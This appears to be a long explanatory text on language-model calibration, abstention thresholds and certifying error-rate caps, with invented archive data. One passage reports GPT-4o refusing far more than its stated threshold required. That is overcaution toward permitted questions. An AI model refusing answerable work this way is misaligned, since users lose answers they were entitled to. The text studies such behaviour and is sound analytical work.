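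When a model states many different confidence values, few answers share each one, so evaluators usually group nearby values into bins, such as 0.80 to 0.90. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can then cancel out. Suppose half of the answers in that bin have a stated confidence of 0.81 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have a stated confidence of 0.89 and are always right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin appears to have no error. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports expected calibration error but ranks models by the Brier score, which needs no bins.

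### The Brier score and ranking ability

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A lower score is better. A wrong answer given with 0.97 confidence has a squared difference of 0.94, while a right answer at the same confidence has one of 0.0009. The archive assistant's Brier score is 0.137.

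Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the system states s. The expected squared difference is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when s equals p, so a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. The second term is largest when p is 0.5, and no choice of s can reduce it.

A system's stated confidence can be very well calibrated without separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Suppose the archive replaced every stated confidence with 0.82, the overall share of assertions that are correct. The table compares this constant with the assistant's stated confidences and includes AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

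| Measure (invented data) | Assistant's own confidence | 0.82 every time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected calibration error | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| Brier score | 0.137 | 0.148 |
| Part of the Brier score due to miscalibration | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The constant has almost no calibration error, but the archive can't use it to choose which answers to show. The assistant has the better Brier score because its more confident answers are right more often. Correcting its three stated values to match the observed accuracies would improve its Brier score by only 0.006. Any further improvement would require separating right answers from wrong ones more effectively, or making fewer mistakes.

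AUROC measures only the ranking. It would still be 0.72 if the assistant stated 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 instead of its three usual values, although those figures would be much too low. (The earlier AUROC of 0.775 was higher because it included forced answers to the refused questions.)

Recalibration changes the stated probabilities without changing their order, and Terven and colleagues measured the effect of this alone. On TriviaQA, their model's estimates of whether its own answers were true had an AUROC of 0.779 and a Brier score of 0.314. Recalibration fitted on 500 other questions reduced the Brier score to 0.189 and left AUROC unchanged. With the raw estimates, the filter that showed only answers above the threshold showed answers to 71.0% of the questions. Of those answers, 35.7% were wrong, and the filter scored below constant refusal. With the recalibrated estimates, it had the coverage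 of 20.2% and error rate of 23.0% reported earlier, and scored slightly above constant refusal.

Training a separate selector also improved the ranking, raising AUROC to 0.852 and reducing the Brier score to 0.154. But good averages on both measures do not guarantee a useful filter. On NQ-Open, the selector had a better AUROC than the original estimates (0.787 against 0.648) and a better Brier score (0.172 against 0.237), yet it did worse than constant refusal. Both measures cover all the candidate answers, whereas the filter's score depends on the accuracy of those above t.

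### How well models state their confidence

ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some require precise arithmetic or picturing how objects move. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or a fact that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times each and asked for a probability with every answer. They also tested one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

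The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each participant would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| Participant | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
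| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from its accuracy. Claude's stated confidence improved on a constant confidence by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini's. The volunteer's improved on it by 0.103, the most in the table, although one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

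ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. This baseline can mislead, because the guesser scores well by being usually wrong and admitting it. Claude Opus 4.1 was right on two thirds of the questions and still scored slightly worse than the guesser, yet its confidence was informative, since a constant would have scored 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a clearer failure. It could have reduced its score from 0.367 to 0.247 by stating 55% every time.

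The benchmark counts a refusal as a random guess with a confidence of 25%. If it left refusals out, a model could look better calibrated by refusing questions it would have answered overconfidently. But most of the refusals on the book questions concerned copyright, so some models' scores partly reflect copyright policy rather than uncertainty.

Calibration also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5 Mini had a calibration error of 0.091 on ConfidenceBench. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports errors for the same model of 0.087 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.567 on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 Nano's errors on the three tests were 0.083, 0.088 and 0.473, respectively. Some of the error on Humanity's Last Exam may come from its faulty answer keys, because a model that is justifiably confident in a correct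 answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

### Calibration within grounded and ungrounded answers

A confidence of 0.82 for every answer is accurate on average across the archive's 144 assertions, but it is too low for the grounded assertions, of which 96% are correct, and too high for the ungrounded ones, of which 42% are correct. A genealogist deciding whether to print a date needs to know which kind of answer it is, and cannot tell from a constant confidence.

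*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard than overall calibration. Among answers that have the same stated confidence and belong to the same group, the share correct must equal that confidence. In the paper's example, a model states 0.8 for four answers whose real chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But if one user asks only the first two questions and another asks only the last two, the first user gets right answers 65% of the time and the second 95%.

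The corresponding error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated separately for each combination of group and confidence. For the constant of 0.82, with the archive's assertions grouped by grounding, it is

(106 × 0.142 + 38 × 0.399) / 144 = 0.21

Without the groups, it was 0.001. If the archive instead stated 0.96 for grounded answers and 0.42 for ungrounded ones, the Brier score would fall from 0.148 to 0.091. The assistant's own confidence gives a Brier score of 0.137, so in this example the archivist's judgment of grounding predicts correctness better than the assistant's confidence does.

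The assistant never states a confidence below 0.70, so its average confidence in the ungrounded assertions must be at least 28 points too high. This holds even though the archive's tables don't show how its stated confidence is distributed between grounded and ungrounded assertions.

Manggala and colleagues converted each question and answer into a numerical representation of its meaning, grouped similar pairs and recalibrated the confidence within each group. On five sets of questions, this improved group calibration by roughly 10% to 40%. Their definition allows other groupings, so an archive could group answers by grounding instead, but it would have to judge whether each new answer was supported before stating a confidence.

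Smaller groups also make the estimates less certain. Manggala and colleagues suggest about 50 answers for each confidence range within a group, but the archive has only 38 ungrounded assertions in total. With so few, the true share of correct assertions could plausibly be between about 28% and 58%.

### Testing systems that state no probability

A system that only answers or refuses can still show *calibrated behavior*, which means that at every stated threshold t, it answers when its chance of being correct is above t and refuses otherwise. To test this, an evaluator asks the same questions with different thresholds in the prompt, then forces the system to answer the questions it refused.

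Two checks need no answer key. As the threshold t rises, the system should not answer more questions, and it should never answer a question that it refused at a lower threshold. Moon uses both checks. A system that refuses everything passes them, so passing is necessary but not sufficient, as Moon points out.

The next check compares accuracy with the thresholds. If a system answers a question at a threshold of 0.75 and refuses it at 0.90, the probability that its answer is right should lie between those values. Suppose the archivist states three thresholds, and the assistant drops its least confident answers first as the threshold rises.

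| Questions (invented data) | Number | Share correct | Share required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answered at 0.90 | 80 | 92.5% | Above 90% |
| Answered at 0.75, refused at 0.90 | 40 | 75% | 75% to 90% |
| Answered at 0.50, refused at 0.75 | 24 | 58% | 50% to 75% |
| Refused at 0.50, then forced | 56 | 43% | At most 50% |

The assistant passes, but only barely in the second row, even though its stated confidence is 7 points too high on average. The choice of thresholds helped it. At a threshold of 0.80, it would presumably still have answered the 40 questions for which it states 0.85, and 75% correct would have been too low. Testing at more thresholds makes such failures easier to find.

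Average accuracy above t can hide groups of answers that fall below it. Suppose the assistant answered all 144 questions at a threshold of 0.75. It would get 82% of them right, but only 42% of the 38 ungrounded assertions among them would be right. Dividing the answers by threshold, grounding or topic can reveal such groups. Even then, the 40 answers in the table's second row might consist of 20 that were certain to be right and 20 that had a 50% chance. An evaluator can therefore show that a group's average accuracy is above t, but not that each assertion's probability of being correct is.

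Refusals raise the same difficulty. With one prompt in Moon's study, the model OLMo 3 7B refused 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. When forced to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so on average the refusals were appropriate. But the average doesn't show whether the model could have identified the questions it would get right. A forced answer may also differ from the one the model assessed when it refused, and Moon found that comparisons between refusals and measures of confidence changed depending on how such cases were treated.

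### What models do when the threshold changes

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt stated an error penalty L of up to 100 and asked the model for its confidence, so the researchers could compare each decision to answer or refuse with the one that confidence implied. Raising the penalty hardly changed the models' refusal rate, stated confidence or accuracy.

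The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, which correspond to thresholds t of at least 0.91. A right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t.

| Model | Decisions that matched stated confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with rule applied to stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
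| GPT-5 Nano | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but do not act on it. These large gains are weak evidence that the models have this information, because a rule that refuses nearly every question scores close to zero whether or not the confidence is informative, and all ten models stayed below zero. The results on GPQA Diamond are more convincing because constant refusal would have been a poor choice there, and applying the rule raised GPT-5 Mini's average score over all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320.

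Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold in Kalai and colleagues' words. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions refused.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
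| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line had a very large effect, but changing the threshold had almost none. With the line, refusals were already so common that they had little room to increase as the threshold became stricter, but they did not increase without the line either. Without it, an average of 13.5% of a model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds, because the model refused a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were obeying a strict threshold.

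To test whether poor self-knowledge was to blame, Moon also showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), and asked whether to give the answer under a certain threshold. On a scale where 1 means using the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still hardly changed how often they refused ordinary questions.

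When the threshold is applied outside the model, coverage cannot rise with t. Moon recalibrated the models' estimates of whether their answers were true and showed only answers with estimates above t. At thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, the filter let through answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. The recalibration used labeled questions from the same test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to a set with many obscure subjects, the filter scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than refusing every question would.

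The models in Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, responded much more strongly. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first had each model answer without the option to refuse, and used the probability it gave its chosen option as its confidence. Then they added a fifth option for refusing. GPT-4o refused 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or refuse when that confidence was about 77%, although the prompt had named no threshold.

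To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found the difference in activity between confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. The refusal rate ranged from 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence to 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. This shows that the pattern of activity affects refusals, but the pattern may not represent only confidence in the answer. The researchers defined confident cases as those where the best answer was much more probable than the refusal option, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly toward or away from refusing.

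Finally, they told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o refused more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than instructed. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or refuse when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent and a small adjustment for difficulty left out. At a confidence of 80%, the switch came at a threshold of about 46%, when it should have come at 80%. At a stated threshold of 10%, GPT-4o needed a confidence of about 60% before it was as likely to answer as to refuse. Accuracy among its answers rose by only about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the threshold.

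### Why the results differ

The comparison below includes Kalai and colleagues' test of stated penalties. Moon reports that their four models refused more often as the threshold rose, but not enough to do better than refusing every question at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90.

| Study | Models | Questions | Effect of a stricter threshold on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten commercial and open models | Exam, science and arithmetic questions | Almost none |
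| Moon | Small open models | Short factual questions | None, or a slight decrease |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | Factual questions with four options | Large increase |
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models of early 2026 | Short factual questions | Increase, but too small |

Moon's results probably differ from those of Kalai's group because the models were different. Moon used the same wording of the rule and also ran four of the small models on questions from a checked version of SimpleQA. None of the four refused detectably more often at 0.90 than at 0.75, whereas the larger models did with nearly the same prompt and task.

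Size does not explain the other differences. Wang's group found almost no response in DeepSeek-V3.2, while Kumaran's group found a clear one in a DeepSeek model from the same V3 family. Prompts are a likelier cause, and the most direct evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma refused fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran's group then changed only the wording, trying 20 paraphrases on the same questions. With 13 of them, Gemma refused more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the group used the one that produced refusals every time.

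The prompts also presented the choice differently. Wang and colleagues told models to give their "best answer" and a confidence figure, which may have encouraged them to answer. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to refuse had little effect, but the request for a best answer remained. Kumaran's group had models rate their confidence silently, then compare it with the threshold. Models that refused would get advice from an all-knowing "oracle", which made refusing more attractive and may help explain GPT-4o's excessive caution.

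The task may also matter. A numbered option for refusing is easy to choose, and Machcha's group found that such an option made models more cautious on medical questions. Nobody has yet tested the same models with both groups' prompts on both kinds of question, so the effects of prompt and task cannot be separated.

The disagreement is partly due to the researchers measuring different things. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence predicts refusal, while Wang and colleagues tested whether each decision falls on the correct side of the threshold. GPT-4o's confidence does predict refusal, but its switch point is so far from the stated threshold that its decisions would often fall on the wrong side. Kumaran's group also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it refused only 4% of questions when first given the option. Their results are therefore better evidence that models can use confidence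 to decide whether to answer than that they usually do. An archive that plans to state a threshold in its prompt needs to test its own model with that exact prompt, since even a request for brevity can change the decisions. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, it answered about 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

### Hedged wording

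A system may also express doubt in words. An answer such as "Probably 1887" has no numerical confidence until someone assigns a number to "probably". Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by having models choose from ten phrases with stated ranges, such as "likely" for 0.6 to 0.7. An evaluator who converts free wording into numbers has to choose the conversion before seeing the results, and should check that readers understand the words the same way.

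A system can also hedge by making a less specific claim, such as "the mill closed in the 1880s". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) automates this. The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, it adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples, then has a language model write a claim that fits the whole set. For a question about a performer's birthplace, the answer widened from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". The method uses labeled questions to determine how wide the sets must be to reach a target accuracy.

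On SimpleQA, Jiang and colleagues found that these wider claims were accurate much more often than the answers that remained after the same model refused the questions it was least certain about. The comparison favors vague claims because their grader accepts any relevant claim that is consistent with the answer key. They measured informativeness separately and found that it fell steadily as the claims widened. A reader who wants to know roughly when the mill closed may prefer "the 1880s" to a refusal, but a genealogist who needs the year still has to search the ledger.

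## Setting a cap on the error rate

Instead of setting a penalty for each error, a user can cap errors at a share α of some total. A cap doesn't specify the value of a correct answer, so the best choice is usually the system with the highest coverage among those that stay within the cap. Because a cap limits only the average error rate, it can allow answers that fail the standard a penalty sets for each one. At a penalty of 4 points, the archive should withhold its 40 assertions with a stated confidence of 0.85. A 20% cap would let the archive show them, because only 13.3% of its 120 most confident assertions, which include these 40, are wrong.

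An evaluator has to estimate the error rate on future questions from a sample and state how certain the estimate is. Suppose the archive wants 95% certainty. This means that if it repeated its whole procedure with many fresh samples of questions, no more than 5% of the samples should lead it to adopt a rule whose true error rate is above the cap.

### Errors among assertions and errors among questions

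The archive assistant's wrong assertions make up 18.1% of its assertions and 13% of all questions. A 15% cap would therefore rule it out if the error rate is measured over assertions, but not if it is measured over all questions.

A cap on wrong answers as a share of all questions is looser than a cap on their share of the answers given, because refusing more questions, even at random, reduces the first share. An assistant that answered 20 of the 200 questions and got 10 wrong would meet a 5% cap on the share of all questions, yet half of its answers would be false. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an uninformative confidence score can meet a cap of α by accepting a share α/p of all answers, where p is the error rate when the system answers everything. The archive assistant's p is 0.29 when it is forced to answer the questions it refused. It could meet a 10%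 cap by showing a random 34% of its answers, and 29% of those would still be wrong. If its confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could show 81% under the same cap.

### Certifying a threshold

An obvious way to meet a cap on errors among assertions is to choose the loosest confidence threshold that meets it on a labeled sample. But a threshold that only just meets the cap on one sample may well exceed it on the next. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests instead. The method works with any model and requires no retraining. For a cap on wrong assertions, it can proceed as follows:

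1. The evaluator fixes the cap α, the permitted chance of failure δ and a list of thresholds, ordered from strictest to loosest, before seeing any results.
2. She sets aside labeled questions that nobody used to build or tune the system. Papers call these a calibration set, although they need not make the stated confidence any more accurate.
3. At the strictest threshold, she counts the assertions the system would show, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
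4. She calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which a sample of n assertions would contain k or fewer errors with probability exactly δ.
5. If the bound is no higher than α, the threshold passes and she tests the next one. At the first failure she stops and adopts the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the system has to refuse everything.

The bound in step 4, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p that solves

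Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

For the archive, with δ = 0.05, the results would be:

| Lowest confidence accepted (invented data) | Assertions | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.97 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.85 | 120 | 16 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| 0.70 | 144 | 26 | 18.1% | 24.2% |

With a 20% cap, the archive can certify the 0.85 threshold and show 120 assertions. With a 15% cap, it can show only 80. With a 10% cap, the first test fails, even though the observed error rate is below 10%.

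Stopping at the first failure keeps the guarantee valid. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too loose, and if the evaluator tried 100 thresholds and took the loosest one that passed, those chances would accumulate. In a fixed sequence, she can adopt a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold on her list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. She could instead divide the 5% among all the candidates, which would let her test them in any order but make each test harder to pass.

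*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, applies similar bounds to question answering and requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. The paper contrasts this with conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of candidate answers large enough to include a right one at a chosen rate. The set usually contains wrong answers too, so it is little help to a reader who needs a single answer, such as a date.

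A sequence that began with the strictest threshold would fail at once, because a single correct answer cannot certify a low error rate. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026), a study of language models that choose among fixed options, begins at the first threshold that accepts enough answers to pass if none are wrong. This starting point depends only on the number of answers, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

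### How many assertions a certificate needs

If a sample contains no errors, the system can still have a true error rate of α and be lucky with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To certify the cap, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to δ:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 10%, we need 29 independent assertions without an error. A 5% cap requires 59 and a 1% cap requires 299. If the sample contains errors, it must be larger. For a 5% cap, we need 93 assertions with one error and 181 with four.

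Suppose the archive uses a grounding gate instead of a confidence threshold, and fixes the gate in advance so that there is only one rule to test. The gate leaves 106 assertions, of which four are wrong. The observed error rate is 3.8% and the upper bound is about 8.4%, so the archive can certify a 10% cap but not a 5% cap. The result is strong evidence against a true rate of 10%, because only 1.6% of samples would then contain four errors or fewer. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 5%, since 38% of samples would contain that few. If the observed rate stayed at 3.8%, the archive would need about 900 grounded assertions to certify the 5% cap.

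In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested how the number of labeled images used for certification affects a filter on a program that classifies small photographs with 92.9% accuracy. The filter used the program's uncertainty to decide which images to accept, and had to keep the error rate among them below 5%. It could accept 70.8% of the test images with 250 labeled images, 80.6% with 500, and 84.8% with 1,000. Two filters that used a less informative signal could certify nothing with 250 labeled images.

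These certificates were unusually demanding because one 95% guarantee covered 315 combinations of filter, threshold and sample size. Each combination was therefore allowed only a 0.05/315 chance of failure, and even a filter with no errors had to accept at least 171 images to pass. With 1,000 images, the uncertainty filter accepted 846 and made 15 errors. If this had been the only combination tested, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 2.7%, but correcting for all 315 raised it to 4.0%. Its error rate on the test images was 2.05%. Despite the paper's title, Gogulapati tested only one trained classifier, and only on clean photographs, so the experiment provides no evidence about shifted data.

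### Capping the average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a different guarantee. It keeps the expected error rate within α when averaged over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn, but any particular sample can lead to a threshold that exceeds the cap. For wrong assertions among all questions, the rule is to take the loosest threshold at which

(W + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

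where W is the number of wrong assertions in a sample of N questions. Adding 1 to both allows for the next question, which the system might answer wrongly.

The archive has 6, 16 and 26 wrong assertions at its three thresholds. Adding one to both the error count and the 200 questions gives rates of 3.5%, 8.5% and 13.4%. If wrong assertions must stay below 10% of all questions on average, the archive can use the threshold of 0.85. The same data can't establish with 95% confidence that this threshold meets the cap, because the binomial upper bound for 16 errors in 200 questions is about 12%. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average guarantee for a gate that releases, withholds or escalates a language model's answer, and counts an error only when the gate releases a false answer.

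The guarantee requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss on any question. This condition holds for wrong assertions among all questions, since a looser threshold can turn a refusal into an error but cannot remove an error. It does not hold for the error rate among assertions, which falls whenever a looser threshold adds enough correct answers. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition keeps the choice of threshold stable when the sample changes by one example, and that this stability produces the guarantee. Other methods with the same stability can therefore have a guarantee too. For a cap on errors among assertions, the binomial tests are more direct.

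Wang, Luo and colleagues show that tightening a risk budget can backfire when a method controls the wrong quantity. Their system translates instructions, such as keeping an object inside a region for a certain time, into formal logic for a robot, and withholds translations that look unreliable. They tested two rules for setting the threshold, using the same reliability scores. One capped accepted wrong translations as a share of all instructions. The other, a standard rule from conformal prediction, controls how often a set of candidates includes the right one. When they used this second rule to accept single translations, a tighter budget made the system accept more of them.

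With a 5% budget, which allows 7.5 errors per 150 instructions, the standard rule accepted as many as 91 wrong formulas, while the rule for the right quantity accepted at most 7.3. Both figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. Part of the difference comes from refusals, because the second rule withheld every translation in three of the nine settings, including the one with 91 errors. In another setting, where the second rule did accept translations, it accepted about 7 wrong formulas and the standard rule about 52.

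Even the better rule did not cap the error rate among accepted translations. With an error budget of 10% of all translations, it accepted 34.7% of translations into one of the three logical languages. If it used the whole budget, nearly three in ten of the accepted translations were wrong.

The reliability score also limits which caps are feasible. One score measured agreement among five repeated translations, so it had few possible values and many translations shared each one. A rule has to accept all the translations that share a value or none of them. In the same language, the lowest cap this score could meet was 27%, compared with 5.8% for a score based on translating the formula back into English, although the two scores ranked errors about equally well. The archive assistant has only three confidence values, so under this rule it cannot meet a cap below 3.5%.

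### Comparing certified thresholds with simpler choices

Developers would not need certification if they could trust a model's stated probabilities or the error rate in a labeled sample. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested both. System One models return a score between 0 and 1 for quick decisions, such as whether to allow a message or discard a document. The models in this study could not refuse, so they blocked the message or kept the document when the decision was uncertain. The cap applied to the share of allowed messages that were harmful, or of discarded documents that were relevant, so it has the same form as a cap on the share of assertions that are wrong.

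Six caps, from 5% to 50%, and 47 combinations of model and dataset gave 282 settings. The certified thresholds had 90% certainty.

| How the threshold was chosen | Settings with a measurable error rate | Share of these above the cap | Average excess, in points | Largest excess, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust the model's score | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Meet the cap on a labeled sample | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
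| Certify the threshold | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The most useful threshold that met the cap on the sample went on to exceed it about half the time, as expected when a threshold only just passes. Trusting the scores exceeded the cap less often, but sometimes by far more. With a 15% cap, 60.9% of the messages allowed using one model's scores were harmful. Trusting the scores can also block too many harmless messages. On another dataset, the model Jev allowed only 68.7% of harmless messages this way. With a certified threshold, it allowed 96.8%, and 12.8% of all the messages it allowed were harmful, which was still within the cap.

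Certification often yields no threshold. At the 5% cap, it produced a threshold in only 10 of the 47 cases. The 7.8% in the table covers only settings with a certificate, but settings without one count as successes under the guarantee. Over all 282 settings, certified thresholds exceeded the cap in 4.3%, within the permitted 10%.

*ThinkJev* applied certified thresholds to language models' answers. A model answered a question directly if its confidence was high enough and otherwise reasoned at length first. With a 5% cap and 95% certainty, Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of 8,359 test questions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. With a 1% cap, it could answer none directly. At the 5% cap, Qwen3.5-9B could answer none directly, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B could answer 6.5%. A model with better overall accuracy can still fail to get a certified threshold, because a few errors among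 its most confident answers can end the sequence of tests early. A fourth model, Qwen3.8-27B, had an error rate of 10.5% with a 10% cap. Ding and colleagues report this as a violation, although the plausible range for the true rate, 9.5% to 11.7%, includes the cap.

### How the guarantee can fail

A certificate applies to future questions only if they come from the same population as the labeled sample. Wang, Luo and colleagues broke this assumption by setting a threshold on instructions of medium complexity and applying it to the most complex ones. Accepted errors rose to 12.3% of all instructions, against a budget of 10%. A filter that withheld unfamiliar instructions brought this down to 7.6%. When they swapped the two groups, the rate was 15.1% and the filter made no difference, because the medium instructions did not look unusual.

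A threshold set with one prompt may not keep the error rate under the cap with another. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on school science questions, with a 10% cap on errors among its answers. When they changed the prompt to ask for explicit reasoning but kept the threshold, 20.3% of the answers were wrong. Resetting the threshold with the new prompt reduced this to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

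A sample is less informative when its questions depend on one another. Several of the archive's questions may rely on the same transcript, so one copying mistake can cause several errors. Ding and colleagues therefore count all variants of one question template as a single observation and scale down the number of errors to match. Suppose the archive's 106 grounded assertions came from only 40 documents. This method would give the archive 40 observations and two errors. The upper bound would rise from 8.4% to about 15%, and the archive could no longer certify its 10% cap.

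Wrong labels can make the threshold stricter or looser. When Salem and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the labels that marked Qwen3-4B's answers as right or wrong, coverage fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. Most of the answers were right, so the reversals mainly marked right answers as wrong, which made the threshold stricter.

A grader that accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect. If the archivist took her answer key from the transcripts, she would mark all four of the wrong grounded assertions as correct. With no apparent errors in 106 assertions, the upper bound would be 2.8%, and she would certify that the gate meets a 3% cap when its observed error rate, graded correctly, is 3.8%. Collecting more questions would not fix this, because the same mistake would affect every new label.

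### Separate thresholds for groups

A system can meet a cap overall while exceeding it for some users or topics, so a change in the mix of questions can push the overall rate above the cap. Salem and colleagues set one threshold using an equal mix of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Across 500 random splits of the data, the error rate among the models' answers exceeded the 10% cap in 47% of splits for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the cap in any split.

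"Hard" here meant a question on which the model itself had low confidence. This could have exaggerated the problem, so the researchers repeated the test using another model's confidence to define difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama, compared with 2% for separate thresholds. For Gemma 3 4B, whose confidence was a poor guide to its errors, even separate thresholds exceeded the cap in 11% of trials with the original definition of difficulty and 7% with the other.

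Each group's certificate has its own chance of failure, so certifying several groups at once raises the chance that at least one fails. The researchers' full method therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the groups. For each question, it tries the threshold for the most specific group first, then the thresholds for broader groups. It sets the broader groups' thresholds using only the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered. The paper calls this conformal risk control, but the method uses binomial upper bounds on errors among answers, as the archive's sequence of tests does.

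The next table compares the full method with a single threshold on an unshifted mix of questions.

| Model and method | Coverage | Wrong, as share of answers | Trials above the 10% cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, single threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, group thresholds | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, group thresholds | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

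Group thresholds reduced coverage by 37 points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Error rates were about 2%, far below the cap, so the method probably withheld many answers it could have shown. For Qwen, dividing the 5% among groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 points, and most of the rest comes from the stricter thresholds on leftover questions.

The single threshold also fails more often than a 5% allowance would suggest, in 9% to 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Their procedure may contribute, since it picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 instead of stopping at the first one that fails. Some trials may also have counted as failures only because of chance in the test questions, when the true error rate was below 10%.

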